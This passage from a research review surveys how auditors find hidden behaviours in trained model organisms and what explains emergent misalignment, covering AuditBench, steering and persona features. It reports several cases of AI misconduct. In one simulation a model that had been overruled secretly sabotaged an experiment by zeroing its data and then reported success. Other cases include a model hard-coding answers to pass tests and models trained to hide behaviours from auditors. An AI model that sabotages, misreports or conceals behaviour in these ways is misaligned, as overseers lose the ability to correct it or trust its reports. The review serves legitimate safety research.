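Its success depended heavily on how the models were trained. Averaged over the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and then on imitating the rewritten answers, compared with 22.2% on models trained on demonstrations and then with KTO. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours, so any estimate of how hard flattery or a secret loyalty is to find has to specify how the model acquired it.

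The choice of tool also made a large difference:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate, all models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Batches of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Batches of conversations in which the model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Batches of answers with the opening words supplied | 51.6% |
| Summaries of tests by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
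| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box, meaning they use only the model's inputs and outputs. In each, a helper model writes up to 100 varied inputs at once. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

Five tools read or changed the model's internals. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that were trained on documents and then trained against confession by imitating the rewritten answers. On models that were trained on demonstrations and then given the same training against confession, the tools changed the rate by less than one percentage point. On models trained with KTO, they lowered it by three to four percentage points.

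A tool can lower the agent's success rate even when the model's internals contain useful evidence. One model hid that it wrote code to pass specific test cases instead of solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Steering towards honesty often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. The results therefore measure how well this agent used each tool, and a better agent might learn more from the same evidence.

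The black-box tools may not keep their lead on other models either. Continuing raw text worked best on models trained on documents, where it reached 86.6% with the easier training against confession. These models had learned about PRISM-4 from raw text, which is probably why raw text brought the behaviour out. Similarly, when the model that favoured Anthropic's staff had to write a user's message, it wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, as users in its training data had. A model whose bias came from a reward might have no such text to reproduce. On the hardest group of models, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

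Even the training history, which is supposed to be known, can differ from what the researchers intended. Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that some models kept writing after their answers and produced the user's reply as well. They traced this to an error in the KTO data, where an average of 11.2% of the training pairs had a user's message as the target. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. A subtler error could have affected the results without anyone noticing.

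Ward lists AuditBench as an example of worst-case model organisms. But Sheshadri and colleagues, who built it, think its models may be easier to audit than models whose behaviour emerged more diffusely, because each was fine-tuned on a narrow set of data. If they are right, an auditor who finds the behaviours trained into these models might still miss behaviours that arise naturally.

### The same habit from seven kinds of training

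*Narrow finetuning is different* (Cloud and Slocum, 2025) gives reasons to expect this. Narrow data leave most of a model's behaviour unconstrained, so the model can develop oddities that broader training would have corrected. Narrow data can also make the subject of the training too prominent. Slocum had trained models to believe false facts, as test cases for auditors, and found that the models brought up those facts in only loosely related conversations.

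AuditBench can't show how much this matters, because its researchers didn't make the behaviours equally strong across training methods, and a model that shows its behaviour more often is easier to catch. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for strength, using small models that had one of three harmless habits: repeating false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military discussions. They installed each habit by seven methods and adjusted the training until nearly all versions showed it at a rate within six percentage points of a reference version's.

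The researchers, whose tools included an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations), still found the habits much more easily in some versions than in others. The ranking of the seven methods changed with the habit and sometimes with the base model. Changing the order of the training data made little difference for the one habit where they tried this, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

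In their most realistic method, Szablewski and colleagues built the habit into a stage of OLMo 2's original training instead of adding it afterwards, which was possible because the model's training data are public. With both activation oracles and steering, the resulting models were nearly always among the two hardest to interpret. Models that learned a habit only by imitating another model organism's answers were also hard to interpret. Activation oracles identified the habit in 16.3% of tests on these imitators, compared with 41.1% for the directly trained models. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that an imitator learns from fairly ordinary answers, while the original organism learned from stylistically odd data that left a clearer trace.

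This is good evidence that the usual way of building model organisms can make the tools researchers test on them look more effective than they are. The evidence comes from models with about a billion weights and harmless habits, so we don't know how big the effect would be in a large model with a dangerous goal.

### Making organisms more realistic

The simplest remedy is to dilute the narrow data with unrelated data, and *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* recommends mixing in as much as possible without losing the trained habit. However, dilution does not reliably make the models harder to read. When Szablewski and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of unrelated data and kept the habit equally strong, activation oracles did substantially worse in two comparisons, substantially better in two, and about the same in four.

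Dilution can also have side effects. Wang and colleagues trained models to show biases on medical questions, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. In all six of their comparisons, mixing in general chat data made the models' written reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's, apparently because the models picked up the style of the chat data.

They recommend checking that an organism keeps its general abilities and writes naturally, as well as that it has the intended behaviour. One way to repair an organism is to average its weights with those of the original model:

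new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

In one model with an age bias, setting q to 0.8 kept the bias at about full strength and brought the model's medical accuracy and reasoning style closer to those of the original model. At 0.6 and below, the bias became too weak.

These results complicate the objection to narrow training. In 19 of the organisms from the *Lottery* study, the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into tokens, tended to show habits more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Damage from training had apparently hidden the habits. Among the medical models, a racial bias was clearer in those that kept more medical knowledge, but a gender bias was less clear in those that kept better conversational ability. These are only correlations, but they suggest that an auditor can't correct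 for unrealistic training by assuming that natural behaviours are always harder to find.

Ward suggests building the same kind of model organism in several independent ways, because a result that holds across all of them is more likely to hold for a real system. Agreement would be weak evidence if every method shared the same flaw, such as adding the behaviour in a short final stage of training. So far, results mostly differ between methods, which at least gives researchers a reason not to rely on a tool tested on only one kind of organism.

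### Behaviours that researchers didn't install

Researchers can also study behaviours that come from a developer's own training. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) used Chinese models that often refuse to discuss subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, or say false things about them. The models occasionally answer correctly, so they have the knowledge. The researchers wrote 90 questions and checked the answers against facts from an uncensored model.

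Some methods from work on model organisms also worked on other models. After fine-tuning on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects, one model revealed 73% of facts over ten answers, up from 26%. Giving models raw text to continue worked too, including on three much larger models. But having the model write the user's message, which had worked on model organisms, produced less honest answers than the model ordinarily gave. Sparse autoencoders, which had helped uncover planted goals, mostly found features tied to the words already in the text.

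This is the most direct test of transfer so far, and the result is mixed. AuditBench's agent had to discover an unknown behaviour, while Casademunt and colleagues knew which facts they were looking for, so the comparison isn't perfect. The censorship is also natural only in that the researchers didn't install it. The developers presumably intended it, and a goal that nobody intended might leave different signs.

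*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) looked for unintended behaviour in unmodified models. In one simulation, an AI research assistant had objected to an experiment that would remove a model's representations of introspection, and its managers had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. In one run, it replaced the data the experiment needed with zeros and reported success. Among eleven other models, only Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly, in one of 20 runs.

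These cases show that models can secretly commit sabotage without being trained to, at least in simulations. They are less useful for testing auditing tools, because no one knows why the models did it. In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini mentioned that it might be in a test, and Lynch and colleagues couldn't establish why it acted as it did. If a tool attributed the sabotage to concern for the other model, there would be no training record to check that explanation against.

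### Evidence that a method transfers

Anthropic has tested its own audit on model organisms. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and didn't flag two harmless ones. They take this as a sign that the audit would catch a current Claude model that was openly trying to do the same. The harmless models are a valuable control, but three successes are too few to show that the method is reliable. A method with only a 37% chance of finding each planted behaviour would still find all three about 5% of the time. To find ten out of ten that often, it would need a 74% chance of finding each one. Neither calculation accounts for the possibility that natural saboteurs differ from trained ones.

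Researchers could get stronger evidence by ranking several methods on model organisms, predicting how they will rank on natural behaviours, and checking the prediction. They would need to use natural behaviours that they already understand from another source. The goblin habit is a good candidate, since OpenAI has both the counts from outputs and the record of the reward. Auditors who had never heard of the habit could compare GPT-5.5 with a model that lacks it and try to identify what was unusual. To test whether the mechanism also transfers, researchers could train a copy of GPT-5.5 to talk about goblins in a different way from the original training, and find a direction that drives the habit in the copy. They could then check whether removing that direction from GPT-5.5 reduces its goblin mentions more than removing a random one. They would need a copy of GPT-5.5 because directions in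 unrelated models aren't comparable.

But people know about the goblins because users found them annoying. Any collection of known natural behaviours will leave out well-hidden ones, which auditors most need to find. Model organisms may remain the only source of known answers for these behaviours, and a tool's failures on model organisms are easier to interpret than its successes. Suppose that half of all models have a hidden behaviour and that an audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit catches 51.3% of the behaviours, as in AuditBench's easiest group, a model that passes still has a 33% chance of having one. If it catches 22.2%, as in the hardest group, the chance is 44%.

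## What do all three kinds of evidence show about emergent misalignment?

Researchers discovered emergent misalignment by accident. It occurs when a model trained on harmful data about one narrow subject also behaves badly on others. They choose the narrow data, but those data contain no instruction to behave badly elsewhere, so researchers have to explain why the behaviour spreads. Different teams have now studied it by examining models' outputs, internals and training.

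### Insecure code and the classroom control

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, each answered with code that contained security holes. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to code. According to Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, they reported that 20% of the model's answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

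Betley's team also trained a model on nearly identical conversations in which the user wanted the vulnerable code for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared. Both sets of conversations contained the same code, so learning to write insecure code can't be enough to cause broad misalignment. The comparison is good evidence about training history because the two runs differ in one known respect, but it doesn't show what differs inside the two models.

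The idea of emergent misalignment is sounder than the measurements of it. Usually, a second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that the resulting rate depends on the judge, the thresholds and the questions, and can reflect a loss of ability rather than a change in behaviour. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on odd but harmless preferences. About 5.9% of coherent answers were misaligned after training on unusual aesthetic tastes and 4.5% after training on scatological ones, compared with 4.0% in an earlier study of insecure code. A rate of a few per cent is therefore weak evidence of whether the training data were malicious.

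Differences in answer length can also mislead researchers. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeatedly misaligned models and then retrained them on good answers. The models seemed to become immune to further misalignment, but this effect disappeared when the researchers evened out the lengths of the answers.

The classroom control, which presents the insecure code as educational, doesn't always reduce misalignment either. When Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on Betley's data, the model gave, if anything, more misaligned answers after training on the code with the educational framing (4.5 to 8.0%) than after training on the same code without it (1.8 to 5.2%).

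Bad advice produces a much clearer effect. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 17 and 35% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned. After fine-tuning on good advice about the same subjects, the rate was never above 0.42%. So harmful advice does cause emergent misalignment, but a single misalignment rate is hard to interpret without knowing which questions were asked, how the answers were judged and what the rate was in a matched control.

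### A feature for toxic characters

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism in GPT-4o, whose weights they could access because they worked at OpenAI. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations on pretraining text, then ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 44 prompts. Out of 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose average activation had risen most after fine-tuning and steered the original model with each. Ten of these controlled misalignment especially strongly. The researchers named the strongest the "toxic persona" feature, where a persona is a character that a model can play. In ordinary text, this feature responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responds to prompts that try to get around a chatbot's rules by asking it to play a character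 who has none. Several of the other nine respond to sarcasm.

Adding the toxic persona feature to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made them less misaligned. The second result is better evidence of how fine-tuning on bad advice causes misalignment. The feature's activation also rose more in every misaligned model in the comparison than in any aligned one.

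The feature's activity was also an early sign of misalignment. When 5% of the fine-tuning data were bad, the feature was already clearly more active, although the models still scored 0% for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared only once the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned many characters in pretraining, some of them nasty. A nasty character would give bad advice, so strengthening that character reduces the loss when the model is trained on bad advice, and the character's other habits get stronger too. They also trained o3-mini by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, and it became misaligned too, which fits this explanation well. A reward is only a score, so the model can't have copied a villain's phrasing from example answers. A version of o3-mini without safety training sometimes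 mentioned a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning.

The toxic persona feature is only part of the mechanism. Steering with it led GPT-4o to recommend illegal acts more often but not to make more factual errors, and none of the ten features alone reproduced the mixture of bad behaviour seen in any fine-tuned model. Wang and colleagues think that finding out how the features interact may require studying circuits.

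### Steering past the fine-tuned rate

Vetter and colleagues subtracted the activations of a model fine-tuned on good advice from those of a model fine-tuned on bad advice about the same subject, instead of comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on medical advice of any kind probably makes medical features more active, so a before-and-after comparison would include changes unrelated to harm.

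From the features that differed most, they picked about 30 per model whose descriptions suggested manipulation, sarcasm, jailbreaks and the like. About a fifth of these made an aligned model misaligned when they steered with them:

| Model | Highest misalignment rate from steering one feature | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 62.08% | 35.00% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 35.00% | 27.50% |
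| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.58% | 22.92% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.25% | 24.58% |

The steering rates are for the best strength that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. The feature that produced the 62% rate responds to requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant, much like the one in GPT-4o. As a control, the researchers steered three of the models with 50 features each, picked at random from those that had also changed most in fine-tuning. On average, these random features produced misaligned answers at most 0.2% of the time, compared with 2 to 5% for the features the researchers had selected. So a feature's meaning matters, but how much it changed in fine-tuning didn't predict how well it steered.

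Training on bad advice may still cause misalignment through other features, as results from two of the other models suggest. Subtracting the features that best induced misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen failed to cure the fine-tuned models across all three subjects. Subtracting another Gemma 2 feature, which produces speeches about ruling the world, worked better and brought the misalignment rate close to 1%. In Llama, fine-tuning had weakened a feature for claims about being an assistant. Adding that feature cut the misalignment rate after training on bad medical advice from 23% to under 2%.

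These experiments support the claim that such features can cause and suppress emergent misalignment. The evidence that fine-tuned models depend on a particular feature comes from subtracting it, and researchers have to check this separately for each model and each kind of bad advice.

### A subspace found in advance

If researchers find a feature by comparing a misaligned model with an aligned one, the fine-tuning may have created it. Nadaf avoided this problem by looking in Qwen2.5-14B before any misalignment training. Nadaf ran the model on the same answer twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as carefully cautious. Since the answer was identical, any difference in its activations had to come from the description of the speaker.

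Nadaf did this for many answers on four subjects, including code, and for each subject kept the four directions that captured most of the difference. On a scale where identical sets score 1, the sets for different subjects overlapped by 0.513 on average. Two random sets of four directions would overlap by only about 0.0008 (4/5,120), because the activations have 5,120 dimensions. The model evidently represents a reckless speaker in much the same way whether the subject is code or sport.

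To test whether misalignment needs these directions, Nadaf removed them from the activations throughout fine-tuning. For a single direction u of length 1, the operation is

h′ = h − (u · h) u

where h is the activation. If h is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Without the removal, 27.7% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned. With it, none were. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%.

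Nadaf then added the subspace to the original model, which had never been fine-tuned on anything harmful. As the strength increased, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and finally 45.4%, while at least 98% of answers stayed coherent. A random vector of equal size had no effect.

The injection result is more convincing than the removal result, because the removal also eliminated the narrow behaviour the model was supposed to learn. Its score for giving bad advice on the training subject fell from 0.90 to zero. If the model never learned to give bad advice, it isn't surprising that it didn't give bad answers elsewhere. The subspace may be specific to misalignment, or the model may need it to play any bad character, and Nadaf acknowledges that the experiment can't show which is true.

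Removing the subspace from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. The rest may come from other routes through the model, or removal may be less effective at that stage. Editing the weights afterwards worked no better. After one such edit, the same dose of the injected vector was still enough to bring the misalignment back. When Nadaf extracted the subspace again from the edited model, about 97% of it lay in the space the edit was supposed to have cleared.

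Nadaf also calculated how the first update of fine-tuning would change the model's preference for misaligned answers. Insecure code raised this preference more than the same code with the educational framing in 69% of prompt groups, so the framing mattered from the start, even though the finished models' answers didn't show it. But the difference was only about 7% of the effect the two had in common, and a first update on harmless chat raised the preference more than either, relative to the size of the update. Most of the first update's effect therefore has nothing to do with bad intent.

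All of these results come from one model with 14 billion weights, Qwen2.5-14B. They are strong evidence that the model had a usable representation of a reckless speaker before it was trained on the harmful data. But it had already been through pretraining and chat training, and the experiment can't show which of them produced the subspace.

### When the evil direction forms

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) provide evidence about the timing in another model in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. They studied 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B, whose developers publish its checkpoints and data. Early checkpoints can't follow instructions, so they gave each checkpoint two versions of the start of a story about a man called Alex, one in which he meant harm and one in which he was harmless. They computed an "evil" steering vector from the difference between the two sets of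 continuations.

The vector could already steer the model after 0.22% of pretraining. It may have existed earlier, but the method only works on models that can write coherent sentences. Vectors from early checkpoints also made the finished chat model more evil, although the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the one from the end of pretraining (1 would mean the same direction). Apertus-8B, a multilingual model trained on different data, showed a similar pattern.

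In OLMo-3, the direction forms during pretraining and persists through later training. But Moskvoretskii and colleagues didn't fine-tune any of these checkpoints on harmful data, so their results don't link the direction to emergent misalignment. The case that a persona exists before fine-tuning and then causes the misalignment therefore relies on OLMo-3 for the persona's early history and on Qwen, Gemma, Llama and GPT-4o for the interventions.

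### Web pages about villains

Vetter and colleagues couldn't check which pretraining documents might have created these features, because the developers of the four models they studied don't publish their training data. Instead, they took a million web pages, spread equally over 24 topics, from Dolma3, an open pretraining corpus. For each of 23 features that could cause misalignment, they ranked the pages by the feature's average activation and read the top thousand.

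Many of the pages were about villains, often on fan sites that describe fictional characters. Others were about domination and coercive control, including first-person accounts of abuse. Features for sarcasm responded to mocking opinion pieces on almost any topic. When the researchers fine-tuned each model on a feature's top thousand pages, 21 of the 23 features became more active.

They then tested whether such pages could produce emergent misalignment. For three of the features, they selected a thousand suitable documents, had a language model write a user question that each document might answer, and cleaned up the text while keeping its content and tone. Fine-tuning on these pairs mostly made the models incoherent. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, in Gemma 3, and 32% of that model's answers were incoherent.

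The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini write new question-and-answer dialogues based on the same documents. These worked considerably better. Gemma 3 reached 10.4%, with under 10% of its answers incoherent. Dialogues based on one model's documents also worked on the other model. Gemma 2 reached 10.8% after training on dialogues based on Gemma 3's documents.

Some of this misalignment came from the format or GPT-4o-mini's style rather than from the villains. When GPT-4o-mini based the dialogues on randomly chosen web pages, misalignment rates were 4.0% in Gemma 3 and 3.8% in Gemma 2, compared with 10.4% and 6.3% for the selected documents under the same training settings. Vetter and colleagues conclude that the content contributed the larger share. This holds for Gemma 3 but not for Gemma 2, where the random pages produced 60% as much misalignment as the selected documents.

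Wang and colleagues had also failed to produce emergent misalignment with human writing. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on real vulnerable code and on people's wrong answers to maths problems, fewer than 1% of the model's answers were misaligned as long as it stayed coherent. According to Vetter's team, nobody has yet produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning on text that people wrote.

Vetter and colleagues suggest, as one interpretation, that fine-tuning links the assistant's role to a character the model already knows, rather than teaching it a new one. On this view, a dialogue in which the assistant talks like a villain teaches the model that the assistant is a villain, whereas a web page about a villain only gives it another example of villainy. This would explain the results, but human-written dialogues with the same content would be needed to separate the effect of the dialogue format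 from that of machine-written prose.

None of this shows that villain pages created the features. A page can strongly activate a feature that the model learned from other text, even if the model never trained on that page. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that finding pages that activate a feature is a weaker kind of data attribution than removing examples and retraining. Testing the claim directly would mean adding or removing villain pages during pretraining, which was beyond their budget.

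Two studies come closer to that test, though neither settles it. Tice and colleagues varied the amount of pretraining text about AIs, which changed the models' later choices, but the study covered stories about AI rather than villains in general. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used an artificial world of simple tasks, each with a "good" and a "bad" version of the right output, and varied the share of pretraining data that used the bad version. After narrow training on the bad version of an easy task, this share made little difference to how far the behaviour spread. For a hard task, the spread to other areas, relative to the change in the trained area, rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 as the share increased. The share was never below 32.5%, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when pretraining contains no examples of the bad version.

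### Choosing a character

*The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic (February 2026), proposes a general theory that would explain most of these results. In this theory, a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is, so the theory predicts that training on an answer makes the Assistant more like a character who would give it.

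A simplified calculation shows how this could explain the classroom control. Suppose a model starts out 99% sure that the Assistant is careful and 1% sure that it is malicious. If a malicious character would slip a security hole into a program half the time and a careful one 1% of the time, each insecure answer multiplies the odds of malice by

0.5 / 0.01 = 50

After two examples, the probability of malice is about 96%. But if the user asks for insecure code to use in a course, both characters would supply it, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 1%. Marks and colleagues think real fine-tuning resembles this kind of updating but doesn't follow it strictly.

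They sort their evidence into three groups, which nearly match the three in this report:

- **Generalisation** covers what happens to a model's behaviour after known training, including emergent misalignment and the classroom control. It links training history to behaviour.
- **Behaviour** covers finished models. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" when someone asked why humans crave sugar.
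- **Interpretability** covers mechanisms, with the toxic persona feature as a leading example.

They also discuss evidence that seems to go against the theory, such as strange mistakes that no human character would make. They attribute these mistakes to the model's limited ability to simulate a character. This may be right, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because almost any behaviour unlike a human's could count as a failed simulation.

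Marks and colleagues point out a possible bias in the interpretability evidence. Features that a model reuses from pretraining may be easier to recognise than ones it develops later. Researchers would then find mostly reused features even if new ones caused much of the model's behaviour. The sparse autoencoder used to find the toxic persona was trained on activations from pretraining text, so it was better suited to finding features from pretraining than ones developed later.

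The theory leaves open how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains. At one extreme, the underlying network has no goals and only the characters do. At the other, the network has its own goals and only plays the Assistant. Marks and colleagues don't think current evidence is enough to decide between these views, and the experiments on emergent misalignment don't settle the question either.

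### Losing the ability to tell characters apart

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) propose that harmful fine-tuning both selects a darker character and damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct. They asked models to answer a 30-item questionnaire about morality while playing each of 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flora. The models rated each statement from 0 to 5, ten times per character.

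After fine-tuning on insecure code, the models gave many more extreme answers. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its answers before fine-tuning and 73% afterwards. Fine-tuning on secure code raised the figure to 48%, so part of the change came from training on code, whether secure or insecure. The models also became less consistent when they repeatedly answered the same question as the same character. A measure of consistency fell by 75% on average after fine-tuning on insecure code, and by 60% after fine-tuning on secure code.

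To look for a mechanism, Costa and Vicente recorded Qwen3-235B's activations for 1,000 characters and estimated how many directions the differences between characters occupied:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance along one direction. PR is 4 if four directions have equal variance, and 1 if one direction has all of it. Moving every character the same distance towards villainy would leave PR unchanged, so a fall in PR suggests some other change. In the final layer, PR was 10.5% lower after training on insecure code than in the original model, a fall about 7 percentage points larger than after training on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, this difference was only half a percentage point.

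This is suggestive evidence about a mechanism, but it comes from one training run for each kind of code. Both fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-235B had also become much less coherent, with their coherence scores on open-ended questions dropping from 99 to about 50. That can't explain the extreme answers from GPT-4o, which stayed coherent, but it makes the geometry harder to interpret. Nobody has yet tested the proposed mechanism by intervening on it. Costa and Vicente suggest training a model on harmful data while forcing it to keep its original answers as each character. If it still became misaligned, collapse wouldn't be necessary for emergent misalignment.

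The two accounts are compatible, and Costa and Vicente expect both processes to occur. But one of their results is evidence against selection being the only process. When they asked the original models to play toxic characters, the models rated statements about caring and fairness low. Most of the models fine-tuned on insecure code rated nearly every statement high, including those about caring and fairness. These fine-tuned models therefore didn't answer like the toxic characters in the test, though other dark characters might answer that way.

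### Whether there is one evil character

Models with emergent misalignment also differ in whether they describe themselves as harmful. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data, then gave each model descriptions of a well-behaved AI and a harmful one and asked which it resembled. Models trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice chose the harmful AI at least 96% of the time. Models trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice chose the well-behaved AI every time. But when asked each question ten times, the models trained on bad security or legal advice gave at least one harmful answer to more than 90% of the questions.

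If all six kinds of data selected the same wicked character, that character should describe itself the same way in every case. The persona selection model could explain differences if some wicked characters are open about being wicked and others lie. This explanation would be more convincing if it predicted in advance which data produce which character. Early measurements suggest that harmful behaviour and self-description depend on nearly independent directions in the activations, so fine-tuning may change one without the other.

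*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* rejects the idea that the model switches to an evil persona. Across 12 combinations of models and harmful datasets, the researchers used the original model's activations to measure how far 822 test prompts were from the training data. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be more harmful on prompts closer to that data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. The researchers did not find this pattern when they instead prompted a model to be evil. Changing the format while keeping the content, by rewriting bad advice as code or insecure code as advice, cut the misalignment rate by about half.

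These results are a problem for a simple version of the persona account, in which the model becomes a villain everywhere at once. They don't rule out a character that the model adopts more readily in contexts like those it trained on. Distance predicts where a model will misbehave, but it doesn't explain why its answers there are malicious and not just wrong. This study also conflicts directly with Nadaf on code. It found that the misalignment directions of models trained on medical advice and on insecure code had almost nothing in common, whereas Nadaf found that code shared the same subspace as the other subjects. The findings could both be right, because Nadaf measured how the original model represents reckless speakers, not what fine-tuning changed, and the three misaligned models whose changes Nadaf did compare had all trained on advice.

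### Data the model doesn't believe

Paulo and colleagues could identify the most influential examples of bad career advice but could not convincingly explain what made them influential. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Knowingly Wrong* that an example's influence may depend on how strongly the model disbelieves what it learns to say. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong but harmless answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sport. After training on slightly wrong maths, 4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with more than 60% after training on the most absurd maths.

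In a second experiment, the researchers taught the model false versions of 12 recent news events, one at a time. In the instructed version, the training answers came from a model told to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. In the story version, they came from a model given a coherent story in which the falsehood was true. The researchers deleted the instructions before training. The story version caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events. Among models trained on the instructed version, the more a model's activations still favoured the truth, the more misaligned it was, with a correlation of 0.96 across the events.

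This fits the persona selection model rather well, since someone who keeps asserting what they know to be false is a liar. But the two versions of the data activated the persona vectors for dishonesty, manipulation and evil about equally, even though one caused more misalignment. Safety filters flagged almost none of either version. Comparing the two versions gives good evidence that the way the data were written matters. The evidence that belief plays a role is only a correlation with a probe, and testing it would require changing the model's belief directly while keeping the training data the same.

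### An experiment on one model

Most pieces of this explanation come from different models. The classroom control worked in GPT-4o and failed in Qwen2.5-14B. The removal experiment used Qwen, the evidence about timing comes from OLMo-3, and the villain pages come from a corpus that Gemma, Llama and Qwen may or may not have been trained on.

Researchers could collect all three kinds of evidence on the OLMo-3 models. Dolma3, which Vetter's study used as a substitute corpus, was built for these models, so a study of them wouldn't need a substitute. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* already shows emergent misalignment in a larger model from the same family. Researchers could look for Nadaf's subspace at each OLMo-3 checkpoint, fine-tune the checkpoints on bad advice, and see whether the misalignment spreads only once the subspace has formed. Testing whether villain pages create the subspace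 would take far more compute, because researchers would have to filter out those pages and pretrain again from random weights. Filtering only the later stages would be too late, since Moskvoretskii and colleagues could already steer with the evil vector after 0.22% of pretraining.
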